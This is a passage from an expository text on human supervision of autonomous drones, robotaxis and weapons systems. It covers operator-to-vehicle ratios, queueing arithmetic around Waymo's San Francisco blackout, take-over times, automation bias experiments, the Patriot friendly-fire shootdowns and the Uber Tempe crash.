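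In one experiment, 64 people directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles, which had eight minutes to collect objects from a building before it blew up. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of vehicles still inside at the end. Before a vehicle could pick anything up, the operator had to find an American city on a map, a task that stood in for interpreting a camera image.

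Operators collected more objects with larger teams of up to six vehicles, but teams of eight brought no statistically significant improvement over teams of six. Operators also lost more vehicles with six than with two. Whether six is the best number therefore depends on how much a vehicle is worth. The scoring subtracted one object for each vehicle lost. If each vehicle had been worth ten objects, a smaller team might well have been better for the same operators.

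Crandall and colleagues built their model from the 16 people who had no extra assistance, and used it to predict how the other 48 would do with improved equipment. Every prediction fell within the margin of error for software that suggested cities on the map and was right 70 to 75 per cent of the time. The predictions were less accurate for vehicles that chose their own destination and set off after 15 seconds unless the operator overruled them. The model predicted the number of objects well, but it also predicted that small teams would lose fewer vehicles than before. They lost more, though the difference was not statistically significant.

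Crandall and colleagues suggest, without claiming to have shown it, that operators trusted the more independent vehicles too much. The model could not have predicted this, because it assumed that new software would change how the vehicles behaved while the operator was busy elsewhere but would not change the operator's own habits. Its prediction for these vehicles was the only one in the study about on-the-loop supervision by itself, and it was too optimistic. When the experimenters combined both improvements, the model again predicted too many objects and too few losses, although nearly all the figures stayed within the margin of error. A designer who uses such a model to justify giving one person more machines should expect its predictions to be too optimistic.

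### Commanding a group

All these calculations assume that the operator deals with one machine at a time. If a single command can direct ten drones, the interaction time per drone falls to a tenth. In the invented case, it would fall to two seconds and the fan-out would be 61.

In a field test by Adams and colleagues, one person supervised a swarm of about 100 ground and aerial robots. The supervisor gave tasks to groups of robots, and the software worked out what each robot should do. Body-worn sensors provided a continuous estimate of the supervisor's workload. It often exceeded the overload threshold, but only briefly, and the supervisor completed the missions. Continuous estimates can detect short overloads that people may not report afterwards, since a person who was overwhelmed for two minutes in an hour may remember the hour as manageable. However, they measure strain, so they can't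 show that a supervisor has missed a stuck robot, because a problem the supervisor hasn't noticed adds no strain.

The figure of 100 also depends on no single robot being essential. If three get stuck, the rest of the swarm can finish the search and someone can collect the three later. A taxi service can't leave stuck cars for later, because each one may be carrying a passenger or blocking an ambulance.

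### Operators as servers in a queue

A company with thousands of vehicles puts requests for help into a common queue, and each goes to the next free operator, rather than assigning each operator her own group of vehicles. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, was developed for telephone exchanges and fits this arrangement well. *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (Mobility Engineering, 2014) describes a model by three US Navy researchers in which tasks are the customers, and people, software and vehicles are the servers. A task can pass from one server to another and come back. For example, the operator sends a boat to an unknown contact, the boat travels there, and the task then returns to her as a picture to identify.

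Three quantities do most of the work:

- The arrival rate is the number of requests per minute.
- The service rate is the number of requests that one operator can finish per minute.
- Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the service rate of all the operators together, which gives the share of their time that they spend busy.

Take an invented fleet that sends 50 requests a minute. Each takes 30 seconds to answer, so one operator can finish two a minute and 40 operators can finish 80. Utilisation is 50/80, or 62.5 per cent. This is within the limit that Cummings and Mitchell draw from earlier studies, in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. (By the same standard, the operator with a fan-out of seven is badly overworked, since the formula keeps her busy 100 per cent of the time. At five drones she would be busy for 100 seconds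 in every 140, or 71 per cent.)

Requests that arrive at random sometimes bunch together, so vehicles may have to wait even when operators have time to spare on average. Under the usual textbook assumptions, requests to a single operator would wait an average of 50 seconds at 62.5 per cent utilisation and four and a half minutes at 90 per cent. If forty operators shared a queue at 62.5 per cent utilisation, fewer than one request in 200 would have to wait, because somebody would nearly always be free. The company's records would show almost instant answers, and a manager might reasonably conclude that the service has plenty of spare capacity.

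That conclusion holds only while the vehicles run into trouble independently. Suppose a shared cause, such as a storm or a faulty map update, triples the requests to 150 a minute. The operators still finish 80, so the backlog grows by 70 a minute. After ten minutes, 700 requests are waiting, and the next vehicle to request help will wait nearly nine minutes for an answer to a 30-second question. If requests then fall back to 50 a minute, the operators can reduce the backlog by only 30 a minute and need another 23 minutes to clear it, so the ten-minute disturbance disrupts the service for more than half an hour in total.

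In practice, the backlog's growth would slow, because a car that is already waiting usually doesn't send another request. New requests would fall as more cars stopped, and the backlog couldn't exceed the size of the fleet. The stopped cars would still hold up traffic behind them. To handle the surge without a growing queue, the company would need more than 75 operators on duty, nearly twice as many as on an ordinary day, and most of them would be idle nearly all year.

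### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for confirmation in a short time that a backlog built up, answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

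According to Waymo's testimony, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, the cars coped early in the blackout, but their requests overwhelmed the system towards evening as more cars met more dark junctions. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. The queueing arithmetic supports his view, since it was defensible for each car to stop and ask, but together they made more requests than the staff could answer.

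Counts of the stalled cars differ slightly. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Waymo would not tell the state regulator how many there had been. Waymo had supplied data by a city hearing on 2 March. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or longer, while KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports more than 1,500 cars. KQED's figure may be a looser description of the same data, since one car can stop several times.

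Most of these stops probably did no more than annoy people, but some blocked emergency crews. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. San Francisco has told the regulator that its own records don't fully show how the cars affected the emergency response.

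A second queue, Waymo's telephone line for police, firefighters and ambulance crews, failed at the same time. City dispatchers called it 31 times that day, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The overload in the first queue had caused these calls, which were about cars that had stopped because nobody had answered their requests.

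Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so freeing one car might require moving another first. In a simple queue, the order of service changes who waits but hardly changes the total wait. Here the order could change the total too, because answering the car at the front of a jam could release five behind it, while answering the fifth car would achieve nothing.

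Waymo is giving its cars information about power cuts so that they ask for confirmation less often, which lowers the arrival rate of requests. It also told the March hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, although it gave no numbers, and had set up a form of triage to deal with urgent problems first. Reducing requests is likely to matter most, because it helps immediately, while extra staff take time to reach their desks. But it also removes a human check. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Confirmations that barely delay a hundred cars can bring a few thousand to a standstill, so as the fleet grows, the company has more reason to let the cars decide alone. Whether that makes the streets safer depends on how often the people answering used to catch mistakes, a figure missing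 from Waymo's account.

Missy Cummings, who wrote the 2008 study of waiting times with Mitchell, thought the power cut showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

### Current ratios

In aviation, the published numbers are still small. In July, *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reported that NASA and Wisk Aero, which is developing a pilotless air taxi, had tested one ground supervisor with three simulated aircraft. The aircraft flew fixed routes between two airfields near San Francisco, among simulated conventional traffic, while the supervisor spoke to air traffic controllers who followed their existing procedures. The test included both routine flights and emergencies. The researchers recorded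 how quickly the supervisor responded, how long tasks were delayed, and how well she knew the situation. They measured workload with two standard questionnaires: NASA's Task Load Index, which asks about several kinds of demand and effort, and the Bedford scale, which asks how much spare capacity a person had left. Ryan reports no results, so the article does not show whether one person can supervise three aircraft effectively.

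In September 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed the Las Vegas police to have one pilot oversee up to four small drones at once. An electricity company in New York received a similar approval in January 2026, and 12 more public-safety agencies followed under a faster procedure. The approvals build on rules for single drones that typically keep them below 200 feet or within 50 feet of a structure, where crewed aircraft rarely fly, and require a receiver that picks up the position signals of nearby aircraft. These details come from Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues*, an advertisement by the maker of the drones, which has an interest in presenting the approvals favorably.

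Several of the uses that Skydio describes need less attention than a ratio of one pilot to four drones suggests. In one, a fresh drone flies out to replace another whose battery is low, and both fly themselves while the pilot concentrates on the emergency below. The pilot can also pause all the drones or send them home with a single click, so if a helicopter appears, the pilot can deal with all four at once. Waymo's cars had no equally safe command on the evening of the blackout, because a car that pauses in a junction can block traffic.

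The ratio is very different for driverless cars. Waymo told the March hearing that it employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, according to KQED. The number of vehicles each operator covers depends on how many operators are on duty at once. If all 70 are on duty at any time, each covers about 43 vehicles. If 70 is the whole workforce and each person works 40 hours a week, only about 17 are on duty on average, and each covers around 180 vehicles. SFCTA says Waymo declined at the same hearing to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles in operation.

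Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the US Senate that the company uses remote operators when a car meets a situation it doesn't know how to handle. Senator Edward Markey then asked Waymo and six other companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. The delay on the link between car and operator varies widely among the companies, and each sets its own limit for a safe delay.

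### What a ratio leaves out

These ratios describe different jobs. The supervisor in the Wisk test follows three flights and talks to controllers about them. A Waymo operator answers questions that cars send as they come in, so she does not watch 43 cars and may never see most of them. The ratio doesn't show whether a person would notice a problem with a car that hadn't sent a question.

Even when the jobs are identical, the number of systems one person can supervise can depend on how often they ask for help. Suppose one operator at each of two sites supervises 30 patrol drones, and each request takes 20 seconds. At the first site, every drone asks for help once an hour, which gives the operator ten minutes of work per hour. At the second, which has more trees and worse weather, every drone asks every five minutes. This creates ten minutes of work every five minutes, so the operator would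 need at least one colleague to keep the backlog from growing. The companies' refusal to tell Markey how often people step in therefore matters more than the number of people they employ.

An operator can miss a time limit even when she is free most of the day. Suppose the 30 drones start 90 detours an hour at random moments, she needs 15 seconds to check each, and each becomes irreversible after 20 seconds. She is busy less than 40 per cent of the time, well below the 70 per cent limit. But about one detour in five starts within ten seconds of the one before, and she can't check both in time. Neither her average workload nor a questionnaire about how tired she felt would reveal this. California has set a time limit for one kind of request. A 2024 state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a telephone line on which emergency crews reach a human operator within 30 seconds. A company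 can work out how many people that takes, provided that it plans for a blackout rather than an average day.

The consequence of delay depends on what the machine does while it waits. A drone that hovers with a full battery loses a few minutes, but if a car blocks a fire engine, someone may lose a house. In both cases, people can see that the operators have fallen behind. An on-the-loop machine proceeds without an answer, so an overloaded operator produces no queue, and the record of a detour the operator never reached looks the same as that of one the operator checked and allowed. San Francisco found out about Waymo's overload because the cars stopped. If they had driven on after ten seconds without a response, traffic would have kept moving, and no outsider could have told how many of the 7,000 crossings a person had looked at.

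## Whether the operator intervenes in time and correctly

An operator who is supervising one drone, with no other tasks waiting, can still fail. She may cancel a dangerous detour a second too late, or cancel a good one and send the drone into the hazard it was avoiding. A designer can calculate before the first flight whether she will have enough time to intervene, but it is harder to predict whether she will decide correctly. Most of the evidence on that comes from accidents and from experiments with students, drivers and members of the public.

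### Adding up the seconds

An intervention takes five steps. The operator notices a change, understands what it means, decides whether to override, and sends the command, and then the machine responds. Each step mostly has to finish before the next can start, so the intervention works only if

noticing + understanding + deciding + sending + machine response ≤ intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which an override still works.

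In a hypothetical case, the patrol drone shows a new path that crosses a power line 100 metres ahead. The drone flies at 10 metres a second, so it will reach the line in 10 seconds. The operator needs 3 seconds to look up from another camera and see the new path, 5 to find the power line on the map and realise that the path crosses it, and 2 to decide that cancelling is safer than letting the drone continue. The click, the radio link and the turn take another second. The total is 11 seconds, so the drone hits the line even though every step was competent.

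A designer could make up the missing second in several ways. With a warning tone, the operator might notice within 1 second. Drawing the power line on the same map as the path might let the operator understand the situation in 2 seconds instead of 5. Slowing the drone to 8 metres a second during any detour that nobody has checked would lengthen the window to 12.5 seconds. If the software chooses a detour 4 seconds before the drone starts to turn, showing the plan immediately would also add those 4 seconds to the window. The last two changes work even if the operator is no faster.

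An operator can intervene too late even if their average total time fits within the time available. An operator who needs nine seconds on average will sometimes need twelve, and the drone may head for the power line on one of those occasions.

### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured much of this sum for drivers of partly automated cars. Take-over time runs from an alert, or a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. The studies' 520 mean take-over times, one for each group and condition, averaged 2.72 seconds.

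The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it shows how long people were content to wait rather than how fast they could act. Comparisons within the same study are more informative, because they change one condition and hold the others constant:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
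| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Take-over can be anticipated | −0.54 s |
| An alert instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second take-over instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Audible alert instead of a visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and audible alerts each rest on five or fewer studies.

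The first row means that when a designer gives people more time, they use up part of it by taking longer to respond. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise, drivers with 3 seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average, while drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04 seconds. The extra four seconds therefore increased the average margin by only about two seconds.

Average take-over times also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual times could have been much longer than the means and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Suppose, for illustration, that take-over times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow the lopsided (log-normal) curve that often fits reaction times. About one driver in eleven would then need more than 5 seconds, and about one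 in fifty more than 7. A manufacturer that allowed 5 seconds because the average was 3 would give many drivers too little time.

The meta-analysis also measured only how fast people took over, not how well they drove afterwards. A driver who took the wheel after two seconds but swerved into the next lane would still score well on this measure. Almost all of the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

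The largest limitation of the 2.72-second figure for a person on the loop is when timing starts. In 486 of the 520 cases, the car alerted the driver to take over, so the figure includes the time to notice an alert but not the time to notice a fault that the machine has missed. The patrol drone gives no alert when it heads for the power line, because its software detects no problem with the route. A designer who used the figure for the drone would leave out the time the operator needs to notice the problem, which may well be the longest step.

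### Misses and needless overrides

An operator who decides in time can still miss a real fault or override a machine that was acting correctly. Efforts to reduce one error usually increase the other, unless she also gets better information.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the drone makes 1,000 detours and 10 of them are bad. An eager operator cancels 9 of the bad detours and about 50 (5 per cent) of the good ones, so only about 15 per cent of her cancellations are justified. A more reluctant operator cancels 6 of the bad detours and about 10 (1 per cent) of the good ones. She looks far more reliable in the records because about 38 per cent of her cancellations are justified, but she lets four bad detours through instead of one.

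The eager operator prevents three more bad detours but makes 40 more needless cancellations. She is therefore the better choice if a bad detour does more than about 13 times as much harm as a needless cancellation. A detour into a power line surely does that much harm, but one that only wastes battery may not, so a single instruction to "cancel if in doubt" can't suit both.

### Why people miss rare faults

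Operators may intervene late or not at all partly because their attention tires. People who watch for rare signals tend to miss more of them as the watch goes on, often within the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. A patrol drone's operator may catch a bad detour at the start of her shift and miss an identical one before her first break. Shorter watches and changes of task can help.

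Operators who are wide awake may also fail to intervene because they don't expect a problem. Suppose one detour in 100 is bad, and the operator sees an odd kink in the new path that is ten times as common in bad detours as in good ones. The kink raises the odds that the detour is bad from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9 per cent, so letting it continue may be reasonable. If the maker then improves the drone until only one detour in 10,000 is bad, the same kink leaves a probability of about 0.1 per cent, and nearly every sensible operator will ignore it. Making the drone more reliable therefore makes a real warning sign harder to believe. An investigator who knows that the drone crashed will find the sign much more obvious than it was to the operator.

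Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation or to miss a problem that the automation did not flag, differs from both of these. An inattentive operator doesn't see the evidence, while one with automation bias may see it and still give the machine's output too much weight. Inattention and automation bias overlap when an operator stops looking because she relies on the machine to alert her. A loud alarm can regain the attention of an operator whose mind has wandered, but if it comes with a recommendation, it may strengthen the bias of one who was already watching.

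### What people do with bad advice

To isolate this effect, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people random advice. Participants in a simulated drone-warfare task saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told them that it could make mistakes, the experimenters reminded them that errors could kill children, and nobody told them whether their answers were correct.

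| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, at a university | 423, online |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. People changed 65.1 per cent of their answers when a plain machine disagreed in a text box, and 67.9 per cent when a talking humanoid disagreed, so making an interface less human in manner would help only a little.

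It is less clear that these participants were foolish. Their initial confidence averaged about 55 on a scale of 100, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as clearly better at the task than they were. Someone who thinks she is right 55 per cent of the time should expect even a perfect adviser to disagree with her in 45 per cent of rounds. The robot disagreed in half of them, a difference that would be very hard to detect over 12 rounds. The participants had no second source to check, and those who stuck to their answers had been more confident in them. The experiment therefore shows how easily people accept bad advice when their own evidence is weak, as it often is for someone watching an indistinct image on a screen.

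Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for studies with soldiers and police. They also suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice. However, their participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it, so thinking first may do little for people who have no further information to consider.

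Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. The countries were the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. The survey described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as thoroughly tested or still in training.

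People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, but this includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. If the advice was right half the time, it would have contradicted their first answer in about half of the rounds, however skilled they were. The rate after a disagreement would then be up to 46 per cent, which is much closer to the rates in the robot experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, though still lower.

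In Horowitz and Kahn's model, people with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most, though the last figure is less certain because few respondents scored near the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. A short course on AI might leave a new operator more inclined to defer to the machine than no course at all.

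People who got all five practice rounds right later switched their answers 18 per cent of the time, while those who got none right switched more than 25 per cent of the time after advice from an AI. Many of the high scorers may have been lucky, because the average practice score was 2.65 out of 5 in a task with two possible answers, which is barely better than guessing. Their scores could have made them more confident without making them better judges, so the difference may not show that skill protects against bad advice. People switched most often when the advice came from a thoroughly tested human analyst, so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to an expert.

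In both experiments, people had to answer every time, and the machine only advised them. A person on the loop has to interrupt an action that is already under way, and nothing prompts her to form her own opinion first. These differences could plausibly make deference worse, although neither experiment tested this.

An operator who takes over from faulty software may keep making its errors. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, published in 2023, reports experiments in which people who had classified images with help from a biased AI continued to make its errors after they lost the aid. In the third experiment, their errors did not decrease once they worked alone.

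### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes both cases. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting systems to the people who use them.) The system first classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and later classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. These were two of the 11 engagements US Patriot units made in the campaign, or 18 per cent.

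The task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Both aircraft were shot down because the software had put them in a category that the batteries were supposed to shoot at.

The settings made such an error more dangerous. According to the task force, the operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.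 Even at that low error rate, nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screen would have been friendly aircraft.

Crews who doubted the classification on their screens had few ways to check it. The task force found that identification friend or foe, the equipment friendly aircraft use to answer a coded radio query, performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The links to other air-defence systems were also weak, so a battery could be "very much alone".

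She would also have had little time. The public summary gives no figure in seconds, and the full report is classified, but a crew that believes a missile is heading for its own radar cannot wait long to check. If the missile is real, it can kill the crew while they hold fire, so a hurried operator had a strong reason to accept the machine's identification.

The training left crews badly prepared for that choice. The Army admitted in a briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills needed to track all aircraft. Hawley adds that operational tests had already revealed the classification problem, but operator training never included this information. He describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question",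 drills that rewarded routine over judgment, and staffing practices that put inexperienced people in key posts.

The general who commissioned Hawley's team was worried about a "lack of vigilance", and the study became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. Its findings fit automation bias much better than inattention. More alert crews would still not have known that the software confused aircraft with missiles. Hawley traces the operators' mistakes to decisions designers, trainers and commanders had made years before, and says that the crews did, in one sense, what the Army had taught them to do.

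The task force recommended giving operators more control over the battery, along with better identification equipment. More control would not achieve much without better identification, because an operator who approves each launch using the same false label will approve the same mistakes. Crews also need practice with confusing cases, but ten years after the shootdowns, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still found Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

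### Tempe in 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. The operator in the driver's seat had been operating it for about 19 minutes, according to the *Highway Accident Report* of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The road was dry and had street lighting, the NTSB notes in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

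The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to an account of the investigation by Smart Cities Dive. Because she was not at a crosswalk, the software did not classify her as a pedestrian who would cross the road, and it repeatedly changed its classification of her. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article, explains that each change reset the tracking, so the software did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. It planned to swerve around her 1.5 seconds before the impact, but dropped the plan when it detected that she was moving. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact.

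Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber's developers had disabled its emergency steering and braking because these behaved erratically, and the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off while the computer drove. The car began to slow gently. It alerted the operator a second later, about 0.2 seconds before impact, and she grabbed the wheel.

The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to use. At 40 miles an hour, the car travelled less than four metres in that time, and the fastest of the 520 average take-over times that Zhang and colleagues collected was 0.69 seconds. The operator could have intervened in time only if she had seen the woman herself, but she was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019).

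An earlier alert might have saved the woman even with a distracted operator. At a steady 40 miles an hour, the car would travel about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. Drivers holding a device took 3.61 seconds on average to react in the meta-analysis, in which time the car would have travelled about 65 metres. Hard braking from that speed on a dry road takes roughly 25 metres, so an average driver would have stopped with about 10 metres to spare, and a slow one might have hit the woman at a lower speed. But 5.6 seconds before the impact, the software had not yet identified a problem. To alert the operator then, it would have had to sound an alarm for every object it could not classify, and a driver who hears dozens of false alarms in an evening soon stops reacting to them.

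Uber faced the same choice between misses and needless overrides when it set up the emergency braking. It switched the braking off to avoid needless stops and left the operator to catch whatever the software missed. Less than five months before the crash, it also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, while GM's Cruise still used two. A second person could have watched the road or noticed that the first was watching a video. Fortune reports that the unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

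Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised the woman and started to brake more than four seconds before impact. This is the company's own estimate, but it implies that the car had enough sensor data to avoid the collision. The operator was the only safeguard in a case that better software could have handled.

The operator in Tempe could see the road without relying on the software, and she could take control at any time by braking or steering, but she was not paying attention. The Patriot crews, by contrast, had a label on a screen and few ways to check it, so watching the screen more closely might not have revealed the error. A second person or a camera that detects when the operator looks away could have helped in Tempe but would have done little to save the Tornado.

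### When supervisors do catch faults

Accidents are a biased sample of supervision, because braking in time doesn't usually lead to a federal investigation. Similarly, the report of the Patriot task force omits how many false tracks the crews correctly left alone. The experiments give a fairer picture because they count successes too.

Those successes are quite common. Drivers typically take over within a few seconds of an alert. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants who had been right at first were less likely to give way to the robot than those who had been wrong, so even people who had only glimpsed the evidence could make some use of it. In the nine-country survey, people with low practice scores made better use of AI advice if they knew more about AI. The share of their changed answers that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70.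 In the study by Mercado and colleagues, participants rejected bad plans more often when they could see the software's reasoning. These results don't amount to reliable supervision, but they do show that a person on the loop can do more than take the blame.

Time is the easiest condition to check. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes human control as the capacity to make informed choices soon enough to influence what the system does. For the patrol drone, a tester can time real operators on the five steps and compare a slow result, rather than the average, with the window. If the slow result exceeds the window, more training is unlikely to recover several seconds, and the drone should fly more slowly or hover until the operator answers.

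Practice helps too. Drivers took control a second sooner on their second attempt, but that attempt usually came soon after the first, so this is weak evidence about an operator whose last emergency was months ago. The site could stage a bad detour about once a week, at times the operator can't predict, to keep her in practice and make real faults less surprising. The site could also use these tests to measure how well she supervises. If she cancelled 45 out of 50 staged detours in time, her true success rate would probably lie between 78 and 97 per cent, assuming that real faults are as easy to spot as staged ones. The site would have to stage the detours where failing to cancel one does no harm.

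She also needs information that doesn't come from the software she is checking. A second camera on a mast could show that the "smoke" is steam, but a larger picture from the drone's own camera might only repeat the mistake. Even a separate camera won't help if the same problem makes both fail, as when both look into the sun.

Finally, the operator needs the authority to stop the machine, and her employer must accept that she will often use it needlessly. The eager operator in the invented example was right in only 9 of her 59 cancellations, but she caught nine of the ten bad detours. A manager who reviewed only the cancellations would see 50 needless ones and might tell her to be more careful. If she obeyed, she would become more like the reluctant operator. The reports would immediately show fewer needless cancellations, but the three extra bad detours she let through might not be noticed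 for months.

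## How operator and system ask and answer questions

The cancel button on the patrol drone's screen lets the operator send a command to stop the detour, but not the reason for stopping it, so the software may compute the same detour again a minute later. The software estimates a 60 per cent chance that the smudge is smoke. The operator knows that the kitchen vents steam at noon, but can't use the button to combine that knowledge with the software's estimate.

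A stop button is still worth having because it takes one movement to use and is hard to misunderstand. To help the operator and machine reach better decisions together, designers have to add other communication channels, each of which takes some of the operator's attention.

### From a stop button to a change of goal

| Channel | Direction | Example for the patrol drone |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button | Operator to drone | "Cancel" |
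| Alert | Drone to operator | "Smoke ahead" |
| Question | Drone to operator, then back | "Is this smoke?" "No, steam" |
| Explanation | Drone to operator | "Turning east to avoid smoke" |
| Proposed plan | Either way, with a reply | "Go east now, or wait five minutes?" |
| Change of goal or permission | Operator to drone | "Check the north gate first, and stay off the school field today" |

A research group at the University of Notre Dame has worked out many of these exchanges for DroneResponse, a system in which several drones help firefighters and other rescuers. *Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones* (2020) describes how the group first focused on what drones should show people and then moved to two-way exchanges.

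Alerts are easy to send, so they accumulate. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes a display that always shows essential alerts and adds others by priority until the screen reaches a set limit.

The designer also has to decide what happens if the operator doesn't answer a question. When a DroneResponse drone detects a possible victim but its vision software seems unreliable, it temporarily puts the operator in the loop by asking her to look at the video and confirm or reject the sighting. If she doesn't answer within a set period, the system logs the failure to respond and the decision returns to the drone.

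The operator does not need to reply to an explanation. DroneResponse builds each explanation from an event, the drone's response and a reason. For example, when there is mist, the drone descends eight metres because visibility is poor.

If one side proposes a plan before acting, the other can still improve it. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) gives the example of a drone that finds someone in a river and has to decide whether to call a second drone with a flotation device. It compares the delivery time with the rescue boat's estimated arrival time. The crew can correct that estimate, and someone watching the video may notice that the victim is unconscious and couldn't hold on to the device, or is already safe on a rock.

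A change of goal or permission lasts longer than a single command. Firefighters who know that victims get tangled in tree roots on the outer banks can tell all the drones to search there first. Permissions determine what a drone may do by itself. A drone normally flies home when its battery runs low. In a man-overboard search, however, a drone that has found the sailor when no other help is nearby would stay, land in the water and serve as a beacon. The operator could overrule this and let it fly home.

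### Explaining two events at once

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested how well people follow such explanations. They analysed answers from 78 online workers, who each watched one of five recorded missions, and from seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. Each recording lasted about 90 seconds, and in some, a drone reported something that wasn't there, such as mist.

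In two of the recordings, two drones reacted to events at the same time and one of them was wrong. With brief explanations, 64 per cent of the workers understood both events, compared with 48 per cent with detailed explanations. If the workers were spread evenly over the recordings, about 16 watched each, so the difference is two or three people. The two groups also watched different missions. The result fits the convoy experiments by Wright and colleagues, but it is weak evidence by itself.

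More strikingly, people were willing to believe a wrong explanation. When a drone mistook an object for a person and began to track it, five of the seven experienced participants accepted that someone was there. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Their study can't quite establish this, because every recording included some explanation of what the drones had inferred, leaving no group without one for comparison. It does show that few people checked, since only about a fifth of the workers said they had looked at both video feeds when two drones reported events at once.

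### The school bus in Austin

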